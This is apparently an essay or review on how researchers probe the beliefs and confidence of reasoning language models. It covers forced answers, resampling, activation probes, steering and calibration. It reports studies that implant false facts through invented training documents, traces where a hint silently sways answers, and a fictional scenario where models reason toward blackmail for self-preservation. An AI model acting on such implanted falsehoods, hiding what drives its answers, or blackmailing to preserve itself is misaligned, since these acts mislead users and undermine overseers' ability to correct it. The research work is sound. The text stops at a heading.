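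Researchers compared several ways of implanting a claim, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. When they stated the claim persuasively in the instructions that precede a conversation, the model used it but often gave it up when someone argued against it. Editing particular weights directly rarely produced a coherent belief. The most successful method was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbooks, in which the claim was true, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. A model taught this way that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, instead of the correct 350°F, would use the higher temperature in a recipe or in code for an oven. It would usually defend such a claim through four rounds of argument with another model.

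The reasoning experiment used Qwen3-32B and six false facts that Slocum and colleagues had implanted with such documents. Two were blatantly false, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. Two were subtle technical errors, and two were false but plausible reports of recent events. The researchers varied the amount of reasoning in four ways. They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought, for increasingly rigorous analysis, or for thinking lasting from five seconds to a full working day. They also used budget forcing to shorten or lengthen the reasoning. In every condition they told the model to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether it contradicted other facts.

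None of the four methods consistently made the model less likely to affirm the false facts, and their agreement is reassuring because each has different side effects. The model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, typically moving towards the truth on the blatant falsehoods and away from it on the more plausible ones. These opposite shifts could cancel out in an average over six facts, but the researchers also found little effect within each category. In one trace, the model mentioned that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

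Slocum and colleagues stopped at 1,200 tokens of reasoning, far fewer than a model might use on a competition problem, because beyond that the model only repeated itself. They suspect that training does not reward models for questioning what they already take to be true, but note that future training might.

This stability is better evidence of a fixed error when reasoning could have exposed the error. A model cannot work out by reasoning alone whether a golfer turned down a contract in 2022, so repeating the false report at every budget is weak evidence. But a model that knows how long the planets take to go round the Sun could work out that the cube law of gravity is wrong, much as it could work out that 1,003 is composite. If it still affirms the law after reasoning critically about it, a representationalist or a dispositionalist would have more reason to call the error a belief.

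Even then, the belief may be limited to certain questions. Slocum and colleagues found that a model with the implanted gravity law used it to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true, apart from the most blatantly false ones, but a probe trained to pick out implanted falsehoods could separate all but the most plausible from genuine knowledge. The researchers rightly caution that this need not mean the model disbelieved the claims, since the probe may have detected some other trace of the invented documents. The gravity example is stronger evidence that the belief was limited, because a differently worded question was enough to get the opposite answer. An experimenter who varied only the reasoning budget would have missed this, and the model's belief would have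 seemed entirely settled.

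## Reading the answer before the reasoning is finished

Separate runs at different reasoning budgets can show that reasoning changes a model's answer, but not when the change happens. To find out when, researchers examine a single trace at several points before it ends. At each point they can make the model answer immediately, sample many continuations, or read its activations. These methods can give different results at the same point because they measure different things.

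### What each procedure measures

For a forced answer, a researcher cuts the trace after t tokens, as in budget forcing. The input is the question with the partial trace and the marker that ends the reasoning ("stop"), and the output is a probability for each possible answer:

F_t(a) = p(a | q, r≤t, stop).

As a control, the researcher can replace the partial trace with other text of the same length. If the answers improve just as much, the content of the reasoning did not cause the improvement.

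Resampling starts from the same cut, but the model goes on reasoning. The researcher lets it finish perhaps 100 times and counts the final answers. If s is a possible continuation, the counts estimate

R_t(a) = Σ p(s | q, r≤t) · p(a | q, r≤t, s), summed over the possible continuations s.

Comparisons are most useful between neighbouring points in the reasoning. If 80 of 100 continuations end in "yes" when they start just after a sentence, and only 50 of 100 do when they start just before it, the sentence made "yes" more likely.

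Using a probe does not change the reasoning trace. The researcher records the model's activations over many complete runs and trains the probe to predict the model's final answer from them. On a new question, the probe takes in activations from the run so far and outputs a score or probability for each answer. It has to work on questions that were not in its training data, and it should do better than an identical probe trained on randomly assigned answers.

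When the model working on 1,003 has just ruled out 13, a forced answer would probably be "prime". But nearly every continuation would try 17 next, so resampling would give "composite" almost every time. F_t describes the answer the model would give from its reasoning so far, while R_t describes the answer it will probably reach. A probe trained on final answers is also scored as correct for predicting "composite" at this point, even though the model has not yet found any evidence for that answer.

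### Forced answers along the trace

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) made models answer at eleven points, from no reasoning to the full trace in steps of 10%. They tested three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broader exam benchmark with options lettered A to J. At each point the model produced a single token, and the researchers recorded the probability of each answer letter.

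The models became more accurate as they got further through the reasoning trace. On GPQA, they answered 31% to 42% of the questions correctly without reasoning and 49% to 73% with the complete trace. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose from between 40% and 50% to between 61% and 79%. The steepest gains came in the last two-fifths of the trace, so on many questions the model could not give the right answer until it had done most of its reasoning.

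Ballon and colleagues also measured what they call decision commitment, the probability that a forced answer gives to the option the model chooses after the complete trace. Its average rose too, but an average can rise in stages even if no single trace grows gradually more committed. This would happen if half of the traces jumped from 0.3 to 1 at the 40% mark and the other half at the 80% mark. The researchers also counted how often the favoured answer changed from one cut to the next. These changes became rarer on MMLU-Pro as the reasoning went on, but they stayed about as frequent for most of the trace on GPQA Diamond, so on these harder questions the models often had not settled on an answer early.

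On 7% to 11% of the GPQA questions and 4% to 5% of the MMLU-Pro questions, the forced answers started right and ended wrong. Lucky guesses would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that the models had the right answer and reasoned their way to a wrong one. On GPQA Diamond the models ended up wrong on 27% to 51% of questions. If their first answers to those questions were random guesses among four options, a quarter of them would have started right, or 7% to 13% of all questions. The same calculation with ten options gives 2% to 4% for MMLU-Pro, slightly less than the researchers found, so a few of the first answers that were right on MMLU-Pro may not have been guesses.

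To check that the content of the trace produced the gains, Ballon and colleagues put other text of the same length in its place:

| Text before the forced answer | Change in accuracy compared with no reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model's own complete trace | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 points |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 points |
| A trace about a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 points |

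Extra length has very little effect, and reasoning about another question can do considerable harm. Shuffled tokens still help somewhat, presumably because they include words connected with the right answer.

The controls show that the text of a trace carries information about the answer. Any capable reader could use that information, so its presence doesn't establish what the model had concluded when it wrote the text. In another experiment, the team took partial traces from one model, cut at points where its forced answer was wrong, and gave them to a second, usually stronger model. With the first fifth of a GPQA trace, the second model was right 21–34% of the time if it had to answer at once, and 43–68% if it could reason further. With four-fifths of the trace, these figures fell to 16–25% and 26–50%, perhaps partly because the questions a model still has wrong so late are harder. The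 second model hadn't written the trace, so its immediate wrong answers can't record a conclusion it reached while writing. They reflect what the text suggested, and a model's forced answer from its own trace may reflect no more than that.

Forced answers can also be wrong for trivial reasons. Qwen3-8B became much less accurate between 90% of the trace and the end. Ballon and colleagues found that 27% of the model's traces contained a typesetting command for boxing an answer, and that this command made the model more likely to choose option A when it had to reply with a single letter.

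### Finishing the same trace many times

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single reasoning trace is a poor basis for explaining a model's answer, because the model could have written many others. In one experiment, they gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They picked 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they chose a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first sentence of that trace, then the first two, and so on, and let it finish 100 times from each point.

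The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the model received more of the trace, with no single sentence responsible. Macar and colleagues conclude that a hint slightly influences many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to double-check. The word "Wait", for instance, appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint.

A gradual rise could mean that the model had not settled on its answer at the start. It could also occur if the hinted model chose B immediately and then built a case for it, because the model that finished these traces had never seen the hint and would have moved toward B only as it was given more of the reasoning. Resampling with the hint left in place would help to separate the two explanations. If the hinted model had decided at once, almost all of its continuations would end in B, even those that start from the first sentence.

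Resampling can also test whether a reason that appears in a trace contributes to the decision. Macar and colleagues ran four reasoning models through a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail someone. The traces contain sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like a motive. Because a model may restate a deleted idea a few lines later, the researchers resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace, then compared the resulting decisions with the original ones. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, more easily than any other kind of sentence, and the decisions hardly changed without them. Sentences that set out a plan influenced the decisions more. Similarly, a model that writes "so it's probably prime" in a trace might have reached the same answer without writing it.

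### Comparing probes with the written trace

The text of a trace may also lag behind what the activations contain. Boppana and colleagues compared how well probes, forced answers and a monitor predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at each stage of their reasoning. The monitor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the partial trace and named the option that the reasoning model seemed to have chosen, or replied "N/A" if it could not tell. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected exam benchmark that mostly tests recall, and the harder ones from GPQA Diamond.

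The type of probe mattered a great deal. A linear probe reading one token at a time predicted R1's answers on MMLU-Redux with only 32% accuracy, against about 28% by chance. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and combines the activations from the whole run so far, reached 88%. The same probe trained on random answers scored 28%. Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe reads information out of the model instead of solving the questions itself. The control is weaker than it looks, because random answers contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions, so even a probe that could solve the questions would have failed. Still, such a small classifier is unlikely to have learned to answer exam questions in 57 subjects from about 5,000 examples.

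On the recall questions, where the final answer was readable early, the monitor caught up with the other two methods only as the trace went on. On the GPQA questions, all three improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how far the probe's rate of improvement differed from the monitor's. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the contrast was smaller, at 0.435 and 0.227. They call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but goes on writing as if it were not. The monitor's instructions probably account for some of the delay, because it was told to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early. But it had the same instructions for both sets of questions, so they are unlikely to explain the difference between the two sets.

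Two of R1's traces show the contrast. When asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the eventual answer was above 90% throughout. When asked what a line of code would print in Python 3, R1 first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90% after R1 had considered each option. At step 38, R1 began to discuss the difference between the two versions, and both its stated answer and the probe's prediction changed.

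Moments of apparent hesitation, such as "But wait", do seem related to uncertainty. In 215 of R1's 522 traces on the recall questions, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that level. These traces contained 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. That difference of about half is too small to support the claim in Boppana and colleagues' summary that hesitations occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts. On recall questions, R1's reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe's reading, whereas GPT-OSS's seemed to come before them, and the pattern changed with the length of the window the researchers examined. So we can't tell from these data whether "But wait" reflects a change inside the model or helps cause one.

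Whether a question can be answered from recall also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues gave the same exam questions to smaller models trained on R1's outputs. Probes on the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace, so this model had to work out answers that R1 could give at once.

*Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, an experiment posted on an online forum, found much less. It trained linear probes on Gemma-3 27B as the model reasoned about 500 MMLU-Pro questions, each cut down to two options. In the A-or-B version of the task, the traces averaged 260 tokens. The probes stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens and came close to the model's own accuracy only in the last ten. The post concludes that models probably do not maintain a readable, evolving belief about the answer while they reason.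 But its probes each read a single token, the method that also failed on R1, so there may have been a belief in a form they could not detect, and the post proposes attention probes as a next step. The experiment also trained its probes to predict the correct answer rather than the model's own, but that should have mattered less because Gemma was right 86% of the time.

The same post describes an earlier forum study, *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which cut reasoning traces short and asked the model how confident it was in an answer. The post's objection is that a model could recognise such a question as an audit and misreport its confidence. A probe has the advantage of not asking the model anything.

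### Answers decoded before the reasoning starts

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) took their readings at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They studied five fairly small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, which write out their reasoning when asked but were not specially trained to. The models had to say whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

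The probe was very simple. Cox and colleagues averaged the activations from runs that ended in "yes", did the same for runs that ended in "no", and subtracted:

w = μ_yes − μ_no.

The result w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and a new question scores higher the more closely its activations point that way. The researchers report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" run scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" run. An uninformative probe has an AUC of 0.5. For anachronisms and social judgments, the AUC was at least 0.98 in every model. For sport it ranged from 0.81 to 0.96, and for logical deduction only from 0.69 to 0.88. Logical deduction was also the task that reasoning tended to help most. For example, Gemma 2 9B went from 65% to 90% correct when it could write out its working.

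A linear probe on a single token worked here, although one had failed on R1. One likely reason is that this probe always read the same position. Another is that "yes" in these tasks stands for something fairly general, such as plausibility, whereas option C means something different in every exam question.

If a model has its answer before it reasons, removing the reasoning should not change the answer. Cox and colleagues took reasoning traces that had led to correct answers and replaced them with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. When they instead substituted misleading reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, between 52% and 78% of the answers on the anachronism task changed. So the models did not need the reasoning to answer, but misleading reasoning often changed their answers. This is compatible with an early belief,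 since a person who is sure that a story contains an anachronism can still be persuaded otherwise.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model they tested, the early readings were considerably weaker than in the other models on every task except anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the trace itself.

### When a model has reached its conclusion

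A model has reached a conclusion, rather than being about to reach it, if it no longer needs the rest of its reasoning. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, locate this point in mathematical problems. They first ask the model to answer five times without reasoning, and keep the problem only if it fails at least four times. They remove any step that simply states the answer, since the model could copy it. They then look for the shortest opening stretch of the trace from which the model, when made to answer at that point, is right in at least four of five attempts, and whatever comes later is checking or repetition.

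In the 1,003 example, this stretch would end at about the point where the trace shows that 17 divides the number. Before then, the model has not concluded that 1,003 is composite, even if it is bound to reach that conclusion. To study belief, an investigator would need to change the method slightly and look for the model's final answer instead of the correct one, because conclusions can be wrong.

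Even within the opening stretch, Nikankin and colleagues could discard most of the steps, keeping 18% to 31% of the stretch on average, depending on the model and the problems. Probes on the activations could tell important steps from removable ones with at least 80% accuracy, before the model had written the steps that would depend on them. A strong language model that read only the text reached 60% at most. The probes detected a step's importance, not the answer to the problem, but the result is further evidence that a trace leaves out information that the activations contain.

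Which of the four verdicts fits a case depends partly on when the model reached its conclusion. We can say that a model believed its considered answer all along only if it had already reached that answer when it gave a different quick one. The recall questions in Boppana and colleagues' study mostly don't meet this condition, because the quick and considered answers agree. The results from their smaller models come closer. Probes of these models often predicted the final answer better than forced answers did, and the researchers suggest that small models cope badly when their reasoning stops abruptly. If so, the forced answer sometimes poorly expressed a conclusion the model had already reached. But the results would look the same if the probes were only predicting where the reasoning would end up.

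The model's behavior on the Python question looks more like a change of mind. The model argued for one answer in its trace, the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%, and then both the trace and the probe moved to another. On the GPQA questions, early readings were near chance, which gives little support for attributing any belief about the answer at the start, so "no belief yet" is the more natural verdict. Someone who prefers budget-relative beliefs can treat F_t as a list of them, one for each length of reasoning. But some entries come from points where the model was only guessing, so the other evidence is still needed to tell which entries are beliefs.

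### Prediction, commitment and use

A probe's success at predicting an answer does not show that the model holds it. Falling air pressure predicts rain before there is any. Similarly, a probe might rely on signs that a question belongs to a type on which the model usually ends up saying "no". Cox and colleagues tried to rule this out by steering, which means altering the activations directly. At every token after the prompt they changed the activations x in one layer to

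x + αw,

where a positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". As a control they pushed equally hard in a random direction at right angles to w.

Pushing along w changed more answers than the control did for every model and task, most clearly in the larger models. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, a shorter account of the work by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, reports that over 50% of answers changed. That figure should be compared with the control, because a push in any direction can damage the model's reasoning until its answers are no better than coin tosses, and this alone would change about half of them. The margin over the control suggests that w has something to do with the answer.

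When steered towards calling a sentence about sport plausible, one model wrote in its reasoning that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the conclusion that followed. Another correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then called the statement saying so implausible. Cox and colleagues argue that the first kind of case shows the model's reasoning was intact, and that the second shows steering can change the answer without going through the written reasoning. But many cases fit neither description. In a random sample of 200 steered traces, a language model classified 108 as containing both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow. We would expect this much incoherence if strong steering often did general damage.

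Steering at every token includes the tokens of the answer, so it may have made the model more likely to write "yes" without changing any conclusion it had already reached. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and say the remedy would be to stop steering before the model states its answer, which they did not try.

A model may also not use the information that a probe can decode from it, and for reasoning models this is the most serious difficulty. On the anachronism task, the probe on GPT-OSS-20B had an AUC above 0.9, yet steering along the probe's direction had a negligible effect compared with the control. The experiment therefore gave no sign that the model relied on the information the probe decoded, and it did not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. A different form of steering might have worked. Boppana and colleagues did not steer R1, so their early readings are stronger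 evidence of what R1 was going to answer than of what it already believed.

Another objection to forced answers is that the interruption may create the commitment it seems to record. A model that must reply with a letter has to choose one, even if it had no view a moment earlier. Macar and colleagues give a further reason for caution about text that a model did not write. In the blackmail scenario and a similar whistleblowing scenario, they inserted sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces changed the decisions relatively little. When they instead resampled at the same point until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and some kinds of sentence stopped the blackmail altogether. An instruction to stop and answer is also text that the model would probably not have written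 at that point.

Ballon and colleagues found similar patterns with different wordings of the stopping prompt. On the recall questions, the probes also found the final answer early in uninterrupted traces, so interruption can't have created the answer there. On difficult questions, though, both methods start near chance, and a forced answer may well be a guess the model makes only because it has to answer.

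Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues address the question of use more directly in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026). They define beliefs as representations of concepts that emerge inside a model in response to an input, and actions as the model's final answers. They gave Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B questions with competing answers, including one that cited an encyclopaedia as saying that the capital of France is New York. The models reasoned in writing before answering. In a second task, the models had to work out which of two people or things a pronoun referred to.

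To measure how strongly "Paris" was present, the researchers took the activations from each layer at each token of the reasoning. They inserted them into a separate run of the same model, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the model then mentioned Paris. With ψ equal to 1 if it did and 0 if it did not, the dominance of a belief b over a stretch of reasoning g is

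BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) Σ ψ(h, b),

where |g| is the number of tokens, L is the number of layers, and the sum runs over the activations h at every token and layer. Reliable sources, unreliable sources and instructions about whom to trust all shifted the balance between the two candidates. That balance predicted the final answer, and when the researchers amplified one candidate inside the model, the answer changed to match in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

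This is good evidence that the model uses such representations. Whether they are beliefs is less certain, because representing New York is not the same as representing it as the capital of France. A trace in which the model rejects the encyclopaedia's claim at length will also contain many representations of New York. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues average over the whole of the reasoning so that a passing mention has little effect, but a long refutation might still affect the average considerably. They also instructed the model, in some cases, to treat the user's word as authoritative. A model that then answers "New York" may be following that instruction without believing the answer.

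The averaging also removes the timing information we would need for the 1,003 case. An experiment could keep that information by pushing the activations towards "prime" early in the trace, at a point where a probe already predicted "composite", and then stopping. If the model then tested 17 and answered "composite", the early state the probe had read probably did not produce the answer. If the model called the number prime even though its trace still contained 17 × 59 = 1,003, that would be much stronger evidence that it had been relying on an earlier conclusion.

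## Whether confidence changes rationally as reasoning continues

A model can keep the same answer throughout its reasoning and still become more or less sure of it. For example, its credence that 1,003 is composite might rise from 0.6 after 100 tokens to 0.99 after 2,000, though it would answer "composite" at both points. Probability theory puts substantial constraints on how credences should change, so we can test whether a model revises its view sensibly more strictly by looking at its credences than by looking at its answers.

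### Ways of measuring confidence

The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number after it has answered. Researchers who can see the token probabilities can instead multiply together those of the tokens in the answer. Another method is to sample, say, ten answers and take the share that agree with the most common one. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers that mean the same, such as "Cambridge" and "Cambridge, UK", and measuring how widely the answers spread over the groups. Researchers can also have another language model read the reasoning trace and estimate how likely the answer is to be right.

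Token probability and agreement between runs can differ after a long trace. The token probability of an answer is p(a | q, r≤b), which depends on the particular trace. If the trace ends with "so 1,003 is composite", the model will then give "composite" a probability close to 1, whether or not the division was correct. Agreement between runs estimates P_b(a | q), which averages over the traces the model might have written. Suppose seven runs out of ten end in "composite" and three in "prime". Each run might give its own answer a token probability of 0.99, although the agreement is only 0.7.

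*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested whether measures of confidence, including token probability and agreement among ten samples, ranked right answers above wrong ones in open-weight models that answer questions about images. Token probability ranked answers well when the model replied directly but much worse after it had reasoned, even where reasoning made the answers more accurate. Agreement among samples still ranked answers well after reasoning, often better than before. In one example, a model measured a 2-inch object as 3 inches long, and the probability of "3" rose as the reasoning trace converged on that figure. Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning. Trace length alone does not explain the effect, since longer traces went with lower confidence on average.

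### Calibration and ranking

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence with the accuracy in each bin, and average the differences:

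ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m. A cruder measure is the overconfidence gap, the average confidence minus the accuracy over all the answers. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the gap but not in the ECE, so the ECE is never smaller than the size of the gap.

A model's confidence can be well calibrated without helping anyone pick out its wrong answers. If a model is right on half of the questions and reports 50% confidence every time, its ECE is zero, but its right and wrong answers have the same confidence. Many studies therefore measure ranking, usually with the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

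Reasoning can make a model's confidence better at ranking right answers above wrong ones while making its calibration worse. Suppose a model is right half of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer before reasoning. Its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance, and its overconfidence gap is 10 points. After reasoning, it is still right half of the time, but it states 95% confidence in its right answers and 80% in its wrong ones. Its AUC rises to 1, because every right answer ranks above every wrong one, but its overconfidence gap grows to 37.5 points. Researchers could truthfully report either that reasoning improved the model's confidence or that it made the model more overconfident, depending on which measure they used.

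### Evidence that longer reasoning breeds overconfidence

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes a "commitment model" to explain how reasoning could inflate confidence. On this account, a language model settles on a hypothesis in the first few tokens of its reasoning trace. Each later token depends on that hypothesis, so the text tends to support it, and the language model becomes more confident as the support accumulates. Accuracy stays the same because the early hypothesis already determined whether the answer would be right.

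The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the assumption that a model never revises its hypothesis is very strong. In the 1,003 example, a model that starts out thinking the number is prime changes its mind when it finds that 17 divides it. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can revise their hypotheses partway through reasoning.

To test the idea, they gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions, such as whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that all C are A. Four prompts asked for no reasoning, two or three sentences, a step-by-step solution, or several approaches with checking. The model then stated its confidence. The average confidence in this table comes from adding the published gap to the accuracy:

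| Reasoning requested | None | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.461 | 0.732 | 0.653 | 0.739 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.954 | 0.981 | 0.989 | 0.984 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.493 | 0.249 | 0.336 | 0.245 |

These results mostly count against the commitment model. Between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, accuracy rose by 28 points and confidence by only 3, so the gap between them halved. The medium budget did worse than the light one, but each budget had only about 40 to 50 usable answers, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But at least one error persisted as the commitment model predicts. Llama gave the wrong answer to a question about a syllogism with complete confidence, both with no reasoning and with a little.

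Hiremath and Hiremath instead base their claim of drift on the ECE, which they report as 0.044, 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015. Those values must be wrong, because each is smaller than the gap at the same budget. The usable answers may also be unrepresentative. Only 42% of responses contained an answer and a confidence that the researchers could score, and an unsure model may be less likely to give a plain number.

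*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, provides better evidence of overconfidence. Mei and colleagues asked four reasoning models to state their confidence in their answers to five sets of questions, and the models often gave figures above 85% for wrong answers. They then compared low, medium and high reasoning effort in two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini.

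The effect of more reasoning effort depended on the questions. Going from low to high effort on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5%. Little changed on StrategyQA, where the models already did well. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose slightly and the ECE rose much more. The models also became more confident in their wrong answers. The paper's summary, that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, fits SimpleQA better than the average over all questions, where both accuracy and calibration improved.

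Even the GPQA result doesn't show that the models got better at judging their own answers. If an overconfident model always reports 90% confidence, its ECE falls when its accuracy rises. If the figures are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, the ECE would have fallen by 10.8 points had their confidence stayed the same. It fell by about half that, so their average confidence must have risen by roughly 5 points.

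### Evidence that exploring alternatives helps

*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) argues that a model needs to reason before it can say how sure it is. Podolak and Verma gave 270 questions, half on mathematics and nearly half on facts, to a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and used budget forcing to control how long it reasoned. With no reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.56, barely better than chance. With up to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUC was 0.80, and accuracy rose from about 40% to 63%.

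Reasoning hardly changed the model's answers to factual questions. With 200 tokens of reasoning, accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%, but the AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. In one trace about the location of the Fitzwilliam Museum, the model first suggested Cambridge, then considered Oxford, noted that Oxford has the Ashmolean instead, and answered "Cambridge" with 95% confidence. Considering rival answers seems to have given the model some information about how secure its first answer was.

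Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden store of confidence, and that the confidence it states summarises the alternatives in its trace. They support this with an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini read the traces and predicted the final answers. At the longest reasoning budget, GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty (AUC 0.841) predicted wrong answers about as well as the model's own confidence (AUC 0.851).

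This evidence is weaker than the researchers suggest. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so they often differed on particular questions. A model that was already unsure might also write a more hesitant trace, and a reader could then detect uncertainty in the text that existed before the model wrote it. The information was also partly available without any reasoning. When the researchers sampled ten direct answers, the semantic entropy of those answers had an AUC of 0.88. The model's direct answers varied more on the questions it got wrong, but the confidence it stated when answering directly did not reflect this.

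*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* and *Read Your Own Mind* disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma report that with 500 tokens the model stated about 95% confidence for right answers and 80% for wrong ones. Its accuracy was 63%, so its average confidence of about 89% was 26 points too high. In *Calibration Drift*, Llama's confidence at its largest reasoning budget was 25 points too high. Both models were still badly overconfident, but Podolak and Verma were mainly measuring whether confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

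The instructions matter as well. Podolak and Verma told their model to keep re-evaluating its confidence and to try not to overestimate it, whereas Llama received no such advice while it reasoned. Mei and colleagues showed that a prompt alone can change confidence greatly. One model dated a commission by the artist Jasper Johns to 1961 with 75% confidence, when the correct year was 1969. When they presented its trace in a new session and asked for flaws, the confidence dropped to 20%. Over the three hardest sets of questions, asking for flaws usually lowered the ECE, although it made Claude's calibration worse. But any prompt that lowers an overconfident model's confidence will tend to improve its ECE, even if it lowers confidence just as much for right answers as for wrong ones.

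The kind of task probably explains the rest of the disagreement. Reasoning can correct a faulty calculation, but it can't supply a date the model never learned, so confidence about obscure facts may rise without justification. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) studied tasks with several correct solutions, where a model can easily stop too early. Longer reasoning found more of the solutions and lowered the model's overconfidence, presumably because each new solution is evidence that there may be others.

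### The martingale property

Calibration compares confidence with the truth. Another requirement concerns how current credences should relate to later ones, and an investigator can try to test whether a model meets it without knowing the right answers.

Suppose a reasoner is about to learn exactly one of several findings, E₁ to E_n. She has a credence P(C) in some claim C, and if she learns E_i she will change it to P(C | E_i) by conditionalisation. Her expected later credence is the average of the possible ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each finding is:

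Σ P(E_i) · P(C | E_i) = Σ P(C and E_i) = P(C).

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second uses the fact that exactly one of the findings will turn up. Her expected later credence therefore equals her present one, which is the martingale property. She may expect her credence to change, but she can't expect it to go up on average, because then she would already have a reason to raise it.

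The trial division on 1,003 provides an example. Once the reasoner described earlier has ruled out every prime factor up to 13, her credence that 1,003 is prime is 30/39, or 0.77. Three of the 39 numbers still in her comparison are divisible by 17. If 17 divides 1,003, her credence will fall to 0. If it does not, 36 numbers remain and her credence will rise to 30/36, or 0.83. The average is

(3/39) · 0 + (36/39) · (30/36) = 30/39.

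She expects a small rise in most cases and a complete collapse in a few, and these balance exactly.

### Whether the property applies to thinking alone

The reasoner in that example received no outside evidence. She treated the result of a division as something she did not yet know, and the proof worked as it would for a weather report. The question doesn't arise for a logically omniscient agent, because thinking never changes her credences. For everyone else, there is a case for applying the property to thought. Someone who has a credence of 0.6 but expects to reach 0.8 on average after reflection would make a bad trade by her own standards: she would sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 60 cents now, while expecting to value it at 80 cents by the evening.

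However, the proof requires her to have credences about what she will find by thinking. The reasoner above could count the multiples of 17, but a model asked a hard question may be unable to predict which considerations it will come across, and trying to predict them would take computation too. It may also think of a possibility it had not anticipated, such as a second meaning of the question. A reasoner should not always trust her later self, either. If she expects that repeating a claim will make her more confident in it, she can predict that her credence will rise without having any reason to raise it now.

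Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor has the property approximately and in the long run, because traders would otherwise exploit the predictable changes. By that standard, a reasoner is at fault only if her confidence changes in a pattern that someone could detect with reasonable effort and keep exploiting. A tendency to become surer of whatever she first thought is such a pattern, since it takes very little computation to notice. So I think the property applies to a reasoning model's thinking, but it rules out only simple, persistent patterns, not a single surprising jump in confidence.

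The expectation in the proof is the reasoner's own, but an investigator who tests for the property averages what actually happened over many questions. Suppose someone mistakenly thinks that nearly all odd numbers around 1,000 are prime. As she tries one division after another, her credence that each number is prime will fall on average, although each change is correct given where she started. The property will hold in an investigator's data only if the first credences are coherent and also fit the facts about such questions. A violation shows that the first credences, the reasoning or both were wrong, but not which.

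### The Martingale Score

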